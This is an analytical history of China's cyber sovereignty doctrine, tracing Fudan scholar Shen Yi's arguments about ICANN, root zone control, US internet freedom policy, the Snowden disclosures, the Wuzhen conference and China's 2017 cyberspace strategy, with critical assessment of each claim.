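# Shen Yi and Fudan University's cyberspace governance base on cyber sovereignty

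## The dispute over who governs the internet, to 2013

Shen Yi (沈逸) is a professor of international politics at Fudan University in Shanghai and director of its research base on international cyberspace governance ("the base"). China's internet regulator and Education Ministry selected ten such bases in July 2018, including Fudan's, according to FDDI, the Fudan policy institute that incubated it. Shen and the base argue for cyber sovereignty (网络主权), the claim that a state's authority over its territory and its independence from other states extend to the networks, users, data and information within its borders. In Shen's view, the main rivals to that principle are a governance model that gives governments no final say and the American policy of "internet freedom", and both extend the power of the United States.

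This position grew out of two disputes that began separately. Through the 2000s, governments argued about the root zone, a technical file that every internet name depends on and that the US government supervised. From 2010, they argued about censorship, after the United States made uncensored access abroad a foreign policy priority. Chinese officials came to invoke "sovereignty" in both disputes.

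### One lookup of a .cn address

When someone in Paris types www.example.cn into a browser, the browser needs the site's numerical address, because computers use these addresses to reach each other. It passes the name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider. If the resolver has no information about .cn, it queries one of the 13 root servers, whose addresses are in a list supplied with its software. The root server has no record of www.example.cn, so it refers the resolver to the servers responsible for .cn. One of those refers it to the servers for example.cn, which supply the address. The browser then connects directly to that address, and the domain name system plays no part in the traffic that follows.

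The root zone is the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .cn, and the servers responsible for each. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee's *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* (2014) describes how the list was changed when the US government still had a role, which it gave up in October 2016. To replace one of their servers, the administrators of .cn filed a request with ICANN, the California non-profit corporation that coordinates names and addresses. ICANN checked the request and forwarded it to the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), with a copy to the American company Verisign. NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorised Verisign to make the change. Verisign edited the file, signed it cryptographically and placed it on distribution servers, from which the operators of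 the root servers collected it. NTIA even had to approve a new telephone number for a registry's technical contact, though ICANN kept such details in a separate database.

NTIA (2014) described its role as "clerical and administrative" and free of any judgement about content. In November 2014 it received 47 requests to change the root zone file, 30 to change the contact database and 22 to assign or reassign a top-level domain, and it answered all of them within a day. A commentator in CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* objected that the agency could bypass ICANN and send Verisign its own instructions, and would have to if Congress or an executive order required it. The two descriptions are compatible, since NTIA was describing what it usually did and the commentator was describing what the arrangement allowed.

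At the extreme, Washington could have ordered Verisign to delete .cn or point it at different servers. As the information stored in resolvers expired, names ending in .cn would have stopped working, or led somewhere else, for everyone who relied on the standard root. The root zone covers only the top level, so editing it could not have removed a single Chinese website while leaving the rest of .cn alone. An edit also could not have cut a cable, cancelled China's numerical addresses, given anyone access to private mail or lifted a censor's filter. The root server operators had no legal duty to adopt a changed file, as the CircleID commentator also pointed out. Chinese providers could have configured their resolvers to use a substitute root that still listed .cn, though their namespace would then no longer have matched the rest of the world's. Much of the lasting damage would probably have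 fallen on people outside China trying to reach it.

Many governments had come to regard their country domains as national resources. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee acknowledged that some governments saw the need for American authorisation as an encroachment on sovereignty, however routine each approval was.

### The arrangement of 1998

In May 1972 Jon Postel, a graduate student in Los Angeles, proposed that a "czar (me?)" hand out the network's official numbers. He kept the lists into the 1990s, largely on Defense Department research money, and the function became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. Commercial growth led to contracts for this work. ICANN incorporated in 1998, and its first stand-alone IANA contract with NTIA followed in February 2000. ICANN did the work under contract "on behalf of the United States Government", according to NTIA's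 *IANA functions*.

Verisign performed its duties under a separate agreement with the Commerce Department. NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement* lists those duties as editing the root zone file, publishing it and distributing it to the root server operators. ICANN, which processed changes to the file, had no agreement with Verisign for this work, so their only contractual link was through the US government.

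Other governments had seats on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee. They could advise ICANN's board on public policy. They could not decide.

ICANN is the usual example of the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part and governments have no final say. In the multilateral model, states decide as formal equals, usually through the United Nations, and everyone else advises or observes. The standard example is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Before 2016, ICANN did not fully fit the multistakeholder model because the US government held a final check on the root zone. Many critics objected to that check without wanting governments to run the internet.

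### The working group of 2005

Governments failed to agree on who should govern the internet at a UN summit on the information society in Geneva in December 2003. They asked the Secretary-General for a study instead, according to the United Nations' *Independent Group Submits Report on Internet Governance* (2005). The resulting Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, who sat in a personal capacity. The first item on their list of priority problems was "Unilateral control by the United States Government" of the root zone.

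The explanation under that heading is narrower than the heading. The group wrote that, for historical reasons, only one government was involved in authorising changes to the root zone file. The entry beside it records that the root server operators had no formal relationship with any authority, including the US government. The group therefore found that the United States had sole authority to approve those changes, but did not find that it ran the internet.

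The members concluded from this that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in international internet governance. They added that oversight should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full involvement of governments, companies, civil society and international organisations. This wording combined the vocabulary of both models, which was evidently still possible in 2005.

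They could not agree on a replacement, and offered four:

- A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, would take over the Commerce Department's functions. ICANN would be accountable to it, and companies and civil society would advise.
- There would be no new oversight body. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee might gain a larger role, and a new forum would give all parties a place to talk.
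- An International Internet Council, with governments in the lead, would handle policy questions that touched national interests, and might make the advisory committee redundant.
- A government-led council would make public policy and appoint a committee to oversee a reformed, internationalised ICANN, which the private sector would lead. A separate forum would seat everyone on an equal footing.

American politicians disliked the exercise. Senator Coleman (2005), in *Internet Governance and the United Nations*, complained that the group had exceeded its mandate. Ambassador David Gross declared that the United Nations "will not be in charge of the Internet. Period". Peter, in *If It's About to Break, Fix It!*, contrasted this statement with a nearly unanimous wish among other governments for some multilateral arrangement. Some of the sharpest criticism of American control came from allies.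 A proposal published on CircleID quotes the EU's spokesman, David Hendon, as saying that many member states "cannot accept that the Americans have control of the Internet in their countries". The complaint about the root zone was never limited to China or to authoritarian states, and its merits do not depend on China's other claims.

It achieved little at the time. A second summit, in Tunis in November 2005, created the discussion forum but left control of the root zone unchanged. NTIA later wrote to ICANN that it had no plans even to discuss changing the roles of the Commerce Department, ICANN or Verisign, as CircleID's *US in Control of Internet Root Zone* reported. In 2012 China joined an attempt to give the ITU a larger role in internet governance, which also failed.

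### The internet freedom agenda

On 21 January 2010 the US Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton, gave a speech in Washington that moved the argument from domain names to content. In *Internet Freedom*, Clinton (2010) named China, Tunisia and Uzbekistan as countries that had stepped up censorship in the previous year, and said the United States wanted "a single internet" that gave everyone the same access to knowledge and ideas. She added a "freedom to connect" to Franklin Roosevelt's four freedoms, meaning that no government should stop people from going online, opening websites or reaching one another. She said this freedom did not protect incitement to violence, and she called hate speech "reprehensible", but she said governments should not use either as an excuse to violate the rights of people who used the internet for peaceful political purposes.

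Nine days before the speech, Google had announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems and that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. Human Rights First (2010) connected the speech with that news on the day it was given. Cai Cuihong (2012), of Fudan's Center for American Studies, argues in *网络空间的中美关系* ("China–US relations in cyberspace") that Washington turned a business dispute into a political one. Cai writes that Clinton issued a statement of concern and backed the company, and that American officials encouraged Google's eventual departure from the mainland market. Clinton's public support is on record, but Cai cites no evidence that officials encouraged the departure.

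Clinton had already promised support for circumvention tools, software that carries a user's traffic around a government's filters. In a second speech, *Internet Rights and Wrongs*, in February 2011, she committed $25 million, which Cai describes as help for activists, dissidents and ordinary users in repressive countries. The governments of Egypt and Tunisia had just fallen, and Cai took the speech as a warning that states that restricted the internet could expect similar unrest.

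American officials acknowledged that the internet freedom policy served American interests. The U.S. State Department described the free flow of information as a matter of "our national and global interests", and listed economic growth and U.S. diplomatic relationships beside the building of democratic societies. Critics who say that internet freedom was foreign policy therefore agree with the department's own account, but a stated national interest does not establish that it was only foreign policy.

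### China's official replies

Tai and Zhu (2022), in *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty*, found that Beijing's earliest response, in the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, attacked Clinton's proposals as hegemonic and did not rest on sovereignty. Beijing's position had changed by June 2010, when the State Council Information Office published a white paper, *The Internet in China*. Wang (2020), in *Cyber Sovereignty at Its Boldest*, quotes its central passage, which holds that "within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" and that others should respect and protect that sovereignty. The white paper did not mention Clinton's agenda, but it defended, point by point, several of the practices she had attacked, above all censorship, and Tai and Zhu reasonably read it as a rebuttal.

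On 12 September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan presented the UN General Assembly with a draft code of conduct for information security. Cai reports that it called on states to combat information that promotes terrorism, separatism or extremism, or that undermines the political, economic and social stability of other countries. Ten days later, at a closed meeting in Yekaterinburg, Russia proposed a draft UN convention that would have banned the use of networks for military purposes or to overthrow governments, while leaving each state wide freedom of action on its own networks. Cai reads these drafts as a protest against American attempts to subvert other political systems through the internet, and as a bid for a say in the rules.

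Clinton's speech and the draft code both accepted that a state may suppress some expression. Clinton did not extend this to peaceful politics. The four governments wanted to include whatever threatened political stability, and in practice each government would judge that for itself.

Chinese writers widely quoted Clinton as calling for a flow of information "free from state sovereignty", but Clinton never said those words. Tai and Zhu could find no reference to state sovereignty in any of Clinton's speeches on the subject. Still, the invented quotation spelled out an implication of the freedom to connect, because a government that may not block websites has lost a power that Beijing counts as part of its jurisdiction.

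### Where the doctrine came from

The phrase "internet sovereignty" is older than the quarrel with Clinton. Wang recalls that in the 1990s some engineers and scholars used it for the self-government of users, free from both states and companies. In Chinese usage it came to mean state authority over the internet. Tai and Zhu trace that usage to scattered mentions in the early 2000s and discuss a 2006 newspaper article that explained the domain name system and warned that whoever controlled it could cut China off from the world. The article's author blamed American dominance of ICANN. Washington could have broken the .cn domain, but that would not have disconnected China from the internet. The author also recognised that isolation might be a greater danger than dependence, a tension that has remained in the doctrine since.

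Tai and Zhu give a historical explanation for why China chose the word "sovereignty" when "security" or "fairness" would have covered much of the same ground. The concept entered Chinese political language in the mid-nineteenth century, as foreign powers were imposing unequal treaties, and successive governments have since drawn legitimacy from recovering what China lost. Officials and scholars attach the word to whatever they feel is under threat, producing what Tai and Zhu call "compound sovereignties", such as education, cultural and currency sovereignty. When the state perceives that foreign influence is weakening its authority over a subject, it reasserts that authority by calling the subject a matter of sovereignty, and then gains credit at home for defending the nation. The state saw such a threat in Clinton's speech and reasserted its authority in the white paper. Internet controls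 that many Chinese users disliked could then pass for resistance to foreign encroachment.

On this account, cyber sovereignty is more a Chinese phenomenon than an authoritarian one. That explains the vocabulary well but the allies less well, because Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan put their names to the 2011 code without sharing China's history of treaty ports. What they shared with Beijing was an interest in controlling political information. Tai and Zhu say plainly that an authoritarian government can use the idea whatever its historical origin. Hong Shen, a different scholar from Shen Yi, also objects to the usual picture in *China and global internet governance* (2016), but because it leaves out the businesses that shaped China's position alongside state agencies.

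In these years the term "cyber sovereignty" was still rare and had no settled meaning. Tai and Zhu counted five Chinese journal articles that used it in 2011 and 13 in 2013; in the print edition of the *People's Daily* it appeared in no articles before 2012 and in five in 2013. Writers close to the army used it to mean defence against online attack. Foreign ministry commentators used it to mean equality among states in the bodies that govern the internet, repeating the old complaint about the root zone. Neither group tied the term to a concrete plan for reforming those bodies.

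## Shen Yi's case against internet freedom and the multistakeholder model, 2013 to 2017

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, an NSA programme that collected data from nine American internet companies. According to press reports that Shen later cited, more than 1,400 items in the American president's 2012 intelligence briefings drew on PRISM. The American law professor Goldsmith (2018) recounts in *The Failure of Internet Freedom* that the NSA also broke into foreign networks directly and tried to weaken encryption tools that the State Department was promoting to dissidents.

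Shen's first response was quite unlike the position he is now known for. Late in 2013 he wrote in *Developing a Code of Conduct for Internet Governance* that the traditional notion of state sovereignty, with its geographical borders, "is not relevant for governing the global cyberspace". He proposed "data sovereignty" instead, under which any person, company or government that uploaded data would keep legal rights and ownership over it. Google had reportedly admitted in 2011 that it gave American law enforcement data stored in Europe. Shen's code would have required permission for such a transfer from both the European side and the owners of the data. He warned that if states kept building firewalls against each other, the internet would lose its most valuable feature, interconnection.

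Shen saw that individuals could hardly defend their data against the NSA, and suggested that they authorise their governments to do it for them. The essay includes no protection for people whose own government wants their data, although Shen had noted that technically advanced states could spy on their own citizens.

### A centre and a periphery

By 2016, in an English-language article, Shen had again made the territorial state central to his argument. He drew its legal basis from the Tallinn Manual, a study by American and European experts of how international law applies to cyber warfare. According to the manual, a state may control the network infrastructure and activities on its territory, whoever owns the equipment. Few Western lawyers would dispute that, but Shen's case depends on what he adds to it, beginning with an account of who owns what.

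He describes a world in which poor countries use infrastructure that rich countries supply. Over half of the more than 2.5 billion internet users lived in developing countries, but by his figures fewer than 10% of Africans were online, against about 60% of people in America and Europe. American and European companies monopolised the market for undersea cables from 1988, when the first transoceanic fibre-optic cable opened, until 2008. Investors put about $10 billion into new cables between 2008 and 2012. Large American and European operators and consortiums supplied 80% of that money, and governments and development banks supplied 5%. Five American and Japanese firms (HP, IBM, Dell, Oracle and Fujitsu) held 84.7% of the high-end server market in 2012. American organisations ran ten of the 13 root servers, European organisations ran two and a Japanese organisation ran one.

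The inequality is real, but these figures measure ownership and market share, and most are weak evidence of control. A bank in Lagos that buys an HP server does not let HP run its network. Shen also reports that 70% of the new cable systems went to sub-Saharan Africa, so American and European money paid to connect the periphery, though ownership stayed at the centre.

The root zone is a better candidate for control. Fang Binxing, whom Chinese media call the father of the country's firewall, argued that no national network could exist independently while name resolution depended on the root, according to a media digest by RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster. Mueller (2015), an American scholar who wanted Washington to give up its role, called the functions behind the root "one of the few centralized points of control" on the internet. It therefore matters who holds those functions, but holding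 them falls well short of controlling the internet, since no traffic passes through the root. PRISM is a more telling case, because the NSA needed no power over domain names to get its data from companies or by breaking into networks.

### American sovereignty without the word

Shen's central charge is that the United States avoids the word "sovereignty" while extending its own across the world. He gives three kinds of evidence from the period after June 2013:

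- Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, defended worldwide surveillance as a requirement of American national security.
- The Pentagon's cyber strategy of April 2015 claimed a right of self-defence that, as Shen reads it, made other countries' networks legitimate targets. In July an unnamed source told the *New York Times* that Washington would retaliate against China for the theft of some 20 million people's records from the US government's personnel office. The options ran from a diplomatic protest to breaching China's firewall.
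- NTIA had announced in March 2014 that it would end its supervision of the root zone and related functions, a change known as the IANA transition. In August 2015 it extended ICANN's contract by a year. NTIA and Verisign were to handle the root zone file in a separate process, with a three-month trial that would start again from zero if the data proved faulty.

PRISM is the best support for Shen's charge. Google and Facebook are American companies, and states ordinarily have the authority to order firms on their territory to hand over data. Such an order has worldwide reach only because the companies have customers everywhere. The root zone evidence is much weaker. Shen saw the trial as a way for Washington to keep control of the process, but engineers would want a restart rule for any change to a file on which every domain name depends.

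He was more precise when writing for a Chinese audience. In *网络安全博弈与中美战略关系稳定* ("The cybersecurity contest and the stability of China–US strategic relations"), Shen (2016) concedes that the United States does not really deny cyber sovereignty in word or in practice. He summarises the American position as holding that a state's sovereignty covers infrastructure and companies on its territory but must not obstruct cross-border data flows, and that the United States may seek the greatest possible freedom of action abroad while taking some account of how other states react. China gives sovereignty priority over data flows. The Shanghai Forum's *Digital Governance* (2017) reports that Xu Weidi of China's National Defence University made a similar concession at a Fudan conference in 2017, saying that Washington does not deny sovereignty in cyberspace but keeps quiet about it in order to expand its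 markets.

The Chinese report also undercuts the complaint about PRISM. In it, Shen says that respect for cyber sovereignty should protect reasonable actions, including intelligence-gathering and the development of necessary attack capabilities. He was answering American anger over the stolen personnel records. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that the breach was traditional intelligence collection, no different from what the United States did, so Shen could fairly call the public outrage a double standard. But a principle that protects intelligence-gathering by states also protects the NSA's. Shen can still object to the scale of the NSA's work and to an advantage that no other state could match, but those objections concern power rather than the violation of a right.

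### Who decides at ICANN

Simon (2014) recalls in *How the United States' Spying Strengthens China's Hand* that in August 2012 the English edition of the *People's Daily* demanded that the United States cede control of the internet, and complained that a private organisation still dominated its governance. Shen developed this complaint into an argument. He writes that at ICANN a small board makes the final decisions and governments may only advise, and that Washington can safely leave matters to private bodies because they are under American jurisdiction.

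History gives Shen some support, since it makes it hard to believe that "private" meant "free of the state". In January 1998 Jon Postel, who still ran IANA, redirected root servers so that two parallel root zones briefly existed. Under heavy pressure from the US government he called it a test, and within a week the change was reversed. The Commerce Department's contracts followed. Shen notes that between October 1998 and May 2001 the department amended its agreement more than a dozen times with the company that edited the root zone file, and then wrote in Verisign, which had bought the company.

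Shen calls ICANN's procedure "top-down", which contradicts his own description of committees drafting proposals and sending them up to the board to accept or reject. Kesan and Gallo, in *Pondering the Politics of Private Procedures*, write that the US government intended ICANN to be bottom-up, with little or no role for governments, and that it became political as each constituency tried to impose its preferences. Shen's claim would be more defensible if he said that proposals come from below, that a few people at the top decide on them, and that a US agency oversaw those people until 2016.

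Having jurisdiction over an organisation also does not mean controlling it. Four months after the first Snowden reports, the heads of ICANN, the Internet Society and the main technical standards bodies jointly called for faster globalisation of ICANN's functions. The Benton Institute's *What Last Week's Anti-US Shift in Internet Governance Means to You* described this as a shift away from the United States. On Shen's account, Washington governed through these private bodies, yet they were publicly asking it to give up control.

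In 2019 Eric Rosenbach and Shu Min Chong of Harvard's Belfer Center made the positive case for the multistakeholder model in a reply to another Chinese theorist, the retired major general Hao Yeli. Their case rests on the role of private operators, who decide which networks connect and where to build them, and do so because connecting is profitable. They add that governments acting alone would lack much of the necessary expertise, and that companies can act as a counterweight to states that overreach.

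That last argument is the weakest. American companies gave the NSA data under PRISM, and Goldsmith finds that, for the sake of the Chinese market, they accept intrusion and surveillance there that they would not tolerate at home. A contributor to an ICANN mailing list complained that fear of "government capture" was sustaining a system of "industry capture". Shen's criticism has a point here, because if companies are to decide, it should be clear whom they answer to. Giving governments the final say would make companies answerable to states, but it would not help internet users whose interests differ from those of both.

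### Internet freedom as regime change

Shen dates the American use of "internet freedom" from 2009 and says its purpose is to encourage non-governmental organisations to bring about peaceful regime change around the world. Goldsmith, who was not serving any Chinese interest, accepts much of this claim, though it sounds exaggerated. Successive US administrations hoped the internet would spread democracy and end authoritarian rule. The Bush administration was already funding anti-censorship tools in 2006, and the Obama administration spent at least $105 million on its programmes. During the 2009 Iranian protests, a State Department official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have cut protesters off. In January 2011 the department worked with American companies to help protect protesters in Tunisia. Hayden described the policy as "laundering money through NGOs to populate software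 throughout the Arab world".

Regime change was only one of several aims. Goldsmith also lists a stable commercial internet, profits for American firms and the export of American ideas about speech and trade, and he notes that European governments also resisted parts of the programme. Tools that get past filters are as useful to students looking for blocked encyclopaedia articles as they are to revolutionaries.

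Shen concludes from the American campaign that China's claim to sovereignty is defensive. He cites US military doctrine on controlling or changing an adversary's information, and argues that the weaker side will naturally insist on its legal authority at home. This reasoning treats information as a weapon and control over it as a form of defence. His lecture slides from January 2015 already listed "extension to content" among the new demands on network security, and presented a State Department campaign against Islamist propaganda as one of the cases.

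The order of events fits this account only in part. Bill Clinton joked in 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like nailing Jell-O to the wall, so the controls came a decade before Hillary Clinton's speeches. China's 2010 white paper claimed sovereignty three years before Snowden's leaks. The idea rose in rank after 2013. ChinaFile's *Beijing Touts 'Cyber-Sovereignty' In Internet Governance* traces its emergence as a foundational policy to the reorganisation that followed the leaks. Besides PRISM, Shen names two other shocks: a 2013 report by the American security company Mandiant on an espionage campaign it labelled APT1, and the US indictment of five Chinese army officers in 2014. Both were accusations that China had been stealing from American networks, so they are odd evidence for a purely defensive account.

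Shen derives four components of cyber sovereignty from Xi Jinping's speeches. A state manages the flow of information inside its territory, makes internet policy independently, and has roughly equal rights with other states in writing international rules. The fourth component is that respect for sovereignty guides how states deal with one another online. Shen admits that the idea is unfinished and says that providing "a more precisely defined cyber sovereignty" is a main challenge for China.

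All four components belong to states. They leave out Shen's 2013 proposal that data sovereignty become part of a person's human rights, and this omission matters most for the first component. Unequal power is a decent argument for the other three, because a country with few cables and no root servers has reason to want its own policies and an equal voice. It may also justify defences against a foreign military that plants false information, but it is no reason for a government to stop its own citizens from criticising it. Goldsmith describes arrests, extralegal detentions and forced confessions of Chinese writers and journalists, which have nothing to do with American ownership of cables, and he says a chief purpose of the controls is to protect the Communist Party.

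In *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty* (2017), Hao tries more seriously than Shen to set limits on state authority. She divides cyberspace into infrastructure, applications and a "core" of law, ideology and political security. States could give up some authority over the first two but not over the core. She defends firewalls as a response to uprisings that outsiders encourage, and promises that China will scale back its own as security improves. Rosenbach and Chong reply that each government would decide what belongs in the core. Germany treats the Wikipedia page on the Tiananmen killings of 1989 like any other page, while China treats it as a threat. Rosenbach and Chong also argue that such a theory has to show that censorship is reasonable, not just call it inevitable.

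This seems to me the objection that Shen's article most needed to meet, and he does not take it up.

Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* raised similar human rights concerns about the code that China and its partners submitted to the UN in 2011 and revised in 2015. It also warned that anger over Snowden's disclosures might win support for the code.

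### The handover of the root zone

Democracies were also angry. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported that Brazil's Congress was considering a law requiring internet companies to store data in the country, and that Deutsche Telekom wanted to shield German traffic from foreign spies. In 2014 Brazil and India each backed changes to internet governance, but Shen considered both attempts inadequate.

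He presented the Brazilian plan, from the NETmundial meeting in São Paulo that April, as a mild reform of ICANN. It would have gradually strengthened governments' advisory role, separated policy-making from the management of the root servers, and limited ICANN's oversight to the three root servers that Verisign and ICANN ran, excluding those that belonged to US agencies and universities. Shen thought that Brazil and its partners lacked the confidence to build a new order, and that their compromise amounted to hoping the dominant country would restrain itself.

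India went much further at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) conference in Busan later that year. It wanted the ITU to take over from ICANN and the internet to work more like international telephone dialling, with each country keeping data under its own jurisdiction and outsiders reaching it through national codes. Shen calls this audacious and procedurally weak. The US government rejected it outright, and had already made clear that it would not hand its role to any body run by governments.

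He expected both efforts to fail. He advised being patient, watching the balance of power, and waiting for "a potential dominating body" that believed in sovereign equality and could restrain itself. Depending on a dominant power in this way weakens his principle of equality among states. It also relies on the self-discipline of the powerful, which he had criticised in the Brazilian plan.

The IANA transition meanwhile went ahead slowly. A *Washington Post* editorial in Lawfare's *The ICANN Transition of Internet Governance* suggests that some Americans grew more cautious after China hosted its first World Internet Conference in November 2014. The eventual plan replaced American supervision with checks inside ICANN. A new "Empowered Community", made up of groups within ICANN, could veto the budget and remove any board member except the chief executive. A new affiliate, PTI, would carry out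 the IANA functions. The US government's contract ended on 1 October 2016, and changes to the root zone no longer needed NTIA's approval.

Shen had begun to soften his view before then. In his Chinese report of March 2016, he described the transition plan as an important step towards fairer governance. In May 2016, at the Shanghai Forum, an annual conference at Fudan, he called the reform symbolic and raised a different question, whether seats and power at ICANN should follow technical strength or number of users. He said that when ICANN began, the countries with the strongest technology also had most of the users, but now China and India had enormous numbers of users while American and European companies still dominated the industry and the technical community.

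Neither answer gives sovereign equality, under which each state would have one vote. If influence depends on the number of users, China and India gain a great deal and a small island state gains nothing. Counting users also doesn't settle who should represent them. ICANN already has a committee for individual users, and there is no obvious reason why a Chinese user's share of influence should go to the Chinese government.

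The outline for the 2017 Shanghai Forum session that Shen chaired praises the handover even more warmly, crediting it with ending nearly 20 years of unilateral monopoly over the internet's core resources and calling it an important step towards a new order that would help to close the digital divide. The next paragraph of the outline refers to America's "continuing unilateral control" of global cyberspace. Both statements can be true only if the root zone was never the main source of American power. The handover changed who approved the root zone file. It built no internet infrastructure in Africa, and ICANN and Verisign remained American organisations under American law. It did not affect surveillance either. Five years after Snowden, Wang Xiaofeng, another Fudan scholar, wrote that the United States was still monitoring the global internet and widening its reach.

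At the session, Chu Nan of the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs .cn, had more practical worries, according to the Shanghai Forum. Chu wanted to know how the IANA functions would operate after the handover, whether the Empowered Community's powers would work in practice, and how Chinese participants could be effective inside ICANN.

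## Wuzhen, the 2017 strategy and the founding of the base, 2014 to 2018

While ICANN was working out how to replace American supervision, the Chinese government began promoting its own principles at a conference it hosted, the World Internet Conference. The conference first met in November 2014 in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, and has held its main annual meeting, the Wuzhen summit, there ever since. In July 2022 it became an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. China Daily (2024) lists six founding bodies: Alibaba, Tencent, the research institute Zhijiang Lab, the registry that runs .cn, China's national computer emergency response centre, and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which is the only one based outside China.

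Cyber sovereignty was already familiar in Chinese diplomacy. Creemers (2020), in *China's conception of cyber sovereignty*, traces it from the 2010 white paper to a 2012 conference on cyberspace in Budapest, where the Chinese delegation put it first among five principles for cooperation. At the first Wuzhen summit, China proposed a declaration with sovereignty as its second item. At the second summit, in December 2015, Xi Jinping made it the first principle of his own programme.

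### Xi's programme of December 2015

Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, named four principles for changing how the world governs the internet: respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. He also made five proposals: that countries build more infrastructure, use the internet for cultural exchange, develop the digital economy, keep cyberspace secure and create a fairer system of governance. Xi called the result a "community of shared future in cyberspace", now usually translated as a "community with a shared future". The phrase applies his broader foreign policy slogan, "a community with a shared future for mankind", to the internet.

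Some of Xi's proposals were fairly specific. He wanted an international convention against terrorism in cyberspace and better legal assistance between countries on cybercrime, and he offered to work with others on investment and technical support for networks in developing countries. He was much vaguer about sovereignty. He said each state had the right to choose how to develop and regulate its internet and what policies to adopt, and to take part in international governance as an equal. In return, no state should seek "cyber hegemony", interfere in another's internal affairs or support online activity that harms another's security.

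Creemers calls such definitions vague and broad, and says their implications for particular legal and policy questions are often unclear. For instance, if a company in Shanghai holds data about people in Germany, both governments can appeal to Xi's principle, which provides no way to decide between their claims.

Xi was equally open-ended about who should govern. He asked for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", in which governments, companies, engineers, civil groups and individual citizens would all have a role and no single party would decide alone. He also called for a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system, almost the same words the UN's working group had used in 2005, but neither phrase makes clear what happens when the parties disagree.

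Xi said that order guarantees freedom, and that states should respect users' right to speak their minds while building good order by law. He said foreign companies were welcome in China as long as they obeyed Chinese law. Google had rejected those terms in 2010.

### How foreigners received it

More than 2,000 people from over 120 countries and regions attended the conference, according to the closing statement in DigiChina's *Wuzhen Initiative*. The political guests came from far fewer countries. Xi's opening greeting named the president of Pakistan, the prime ministers of Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, and deputy prime ministers from Uzbekistan and Tonga. Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had joined China in submitting the 2011 draft code to the UN. Xi greeted no head of government from Western Europe, North America, Latin America or Africa.

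American technology companies showed more interest in the event than American allies did. Cendrowski (2015), reporting for *Fortune*, wrote that LinkedIn's chairman and executives from Apple and Google's parent company were said to be attending. He found little of the excitement usual at a technology conference. Foreign visitors each received a free Xiaomi phone, and reporters at the event could open Facebook and other sites that China blocks. Cendrowski added that a cool reception might not matter to Xi, who controlled the Chinese internet with or without Western consent.

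Eight years later, Xi claimed that his proposals had won widespread international recognition (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony*, 2023). The attendance figures are weak support for that claim, because an Apple executive, for example, has commercial reasons to visit Wuzhen whatever he thinks of cyber sovereignty. The guest list is better evidence, and it suggests that the programme appealed most to governments that already agreed with it.

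Shen attended the Wuzhen summits from the start, and a biography published by the Shanghai Forum records invitations to the first three. Writing as director of the base, Shen (2021) looks back on the series in *我见证互联网大会走过的这8年* ("The eight years of the internet conference that I have witnessed"), an essay for the Party-run newspaper *Global Times*. He presents the summit as an answer to the Snowden disclosures and as China's home venue for presenting its ideas on governance. He writes that it offers an alternative to "cyber hegemony" for countries that want the benefits of information technology without giving up the core interests that sovereignty protects.

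The essay is most informative about what happened outside the formal speeches. Shen values the closed meetings between think tanks, where participants argued frankly about cybersecurity and strategic rivalry. He recalls a vice-president of a global internet platform who came every year with a foreign think tank's delegation, hoping for a practical breakthrough in relations with China. He also remembers the head of Apple walking the lanes of Wuzhen early one morning and posing with volunteers.

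Shen writes that a few countries tried to organise a boycott, but he does not name them or give their reasons. He says others kept attending because they correctly understood the internet's future. Although he had sat through eight years of frank argument, he leaves out the other side's best points and does not mention censorship.

### The symposium of April 2016

On 19 April 2016 Xi chaired a symposium in Beijing on cybersecurity and the spread of information technology, which Premier Li Keqiang attended. The official news agency Xinhua named ten speakers, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Gives Speech at Cybersecurity and Informatization Work Conference* (2016). The last was Shen, whom Xinhua identified as deputy director of Fudan's cyberspace governance research centre. The others included Jack Ma of Alibaba, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, a researcher from an army institute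 and the head of Beijing's internet information office. Xinhua's list confirms Fudan's own account that Shen was one of ten people who reported to Xi.

What he told Xi is unknown. Xinhua listed seven topics that the ten speakers covered, without saying who spoke on which. The topics included core technologies, the duties of internet companies, civil-military integration and the use of new media to build consensus, but not cyber sovereignty or international governance. Xi said that he was "greatly enlightened" and told government departments to study the suggestions and adopt what they could. His remarks were polite and fairly standard, and they applied to all ten speakers.

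Two days later, on 21 April, China's internet regulator, the CAC, called some of the experts back to share what they had learned from the speech. Shen, who had advised Xi on 19 April, was now publicly endorsing Xi's conclusions. Kankanews (2016) quotes Shen as saying that Xi had clearly outlined China's grand strategy for cyberspace, which was a hard mission and an unprecedented opportunity for everyone.

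### The strategy of March 2017

On 1 March 2017 the Foreign Ministry and the CAC published the International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace, with the approval of the Party's leading group on cybersecurity, which Xi chaired. It was China's first comprehensive statement of its position on international cooperation online, and rests on four principles:

- Peace: states should observe the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, settle disputes peacefully and avoid an arms race.
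- Sovereignty: each state governs the internet on its own territory and has an equal part in governing it internationally.
- Shared governance: states take part as equals, and companies, engineers, civil groups and citizens take part too.
- Shared benefits: richer countries should give poorer ones money and technical help to close the digital divide.

The first principle is in tension with a later passage, in which the two ministries warn that military build-up and deterrence in cyberspace damage trust between states and then announce that China will speed up development of its own "cyber force".

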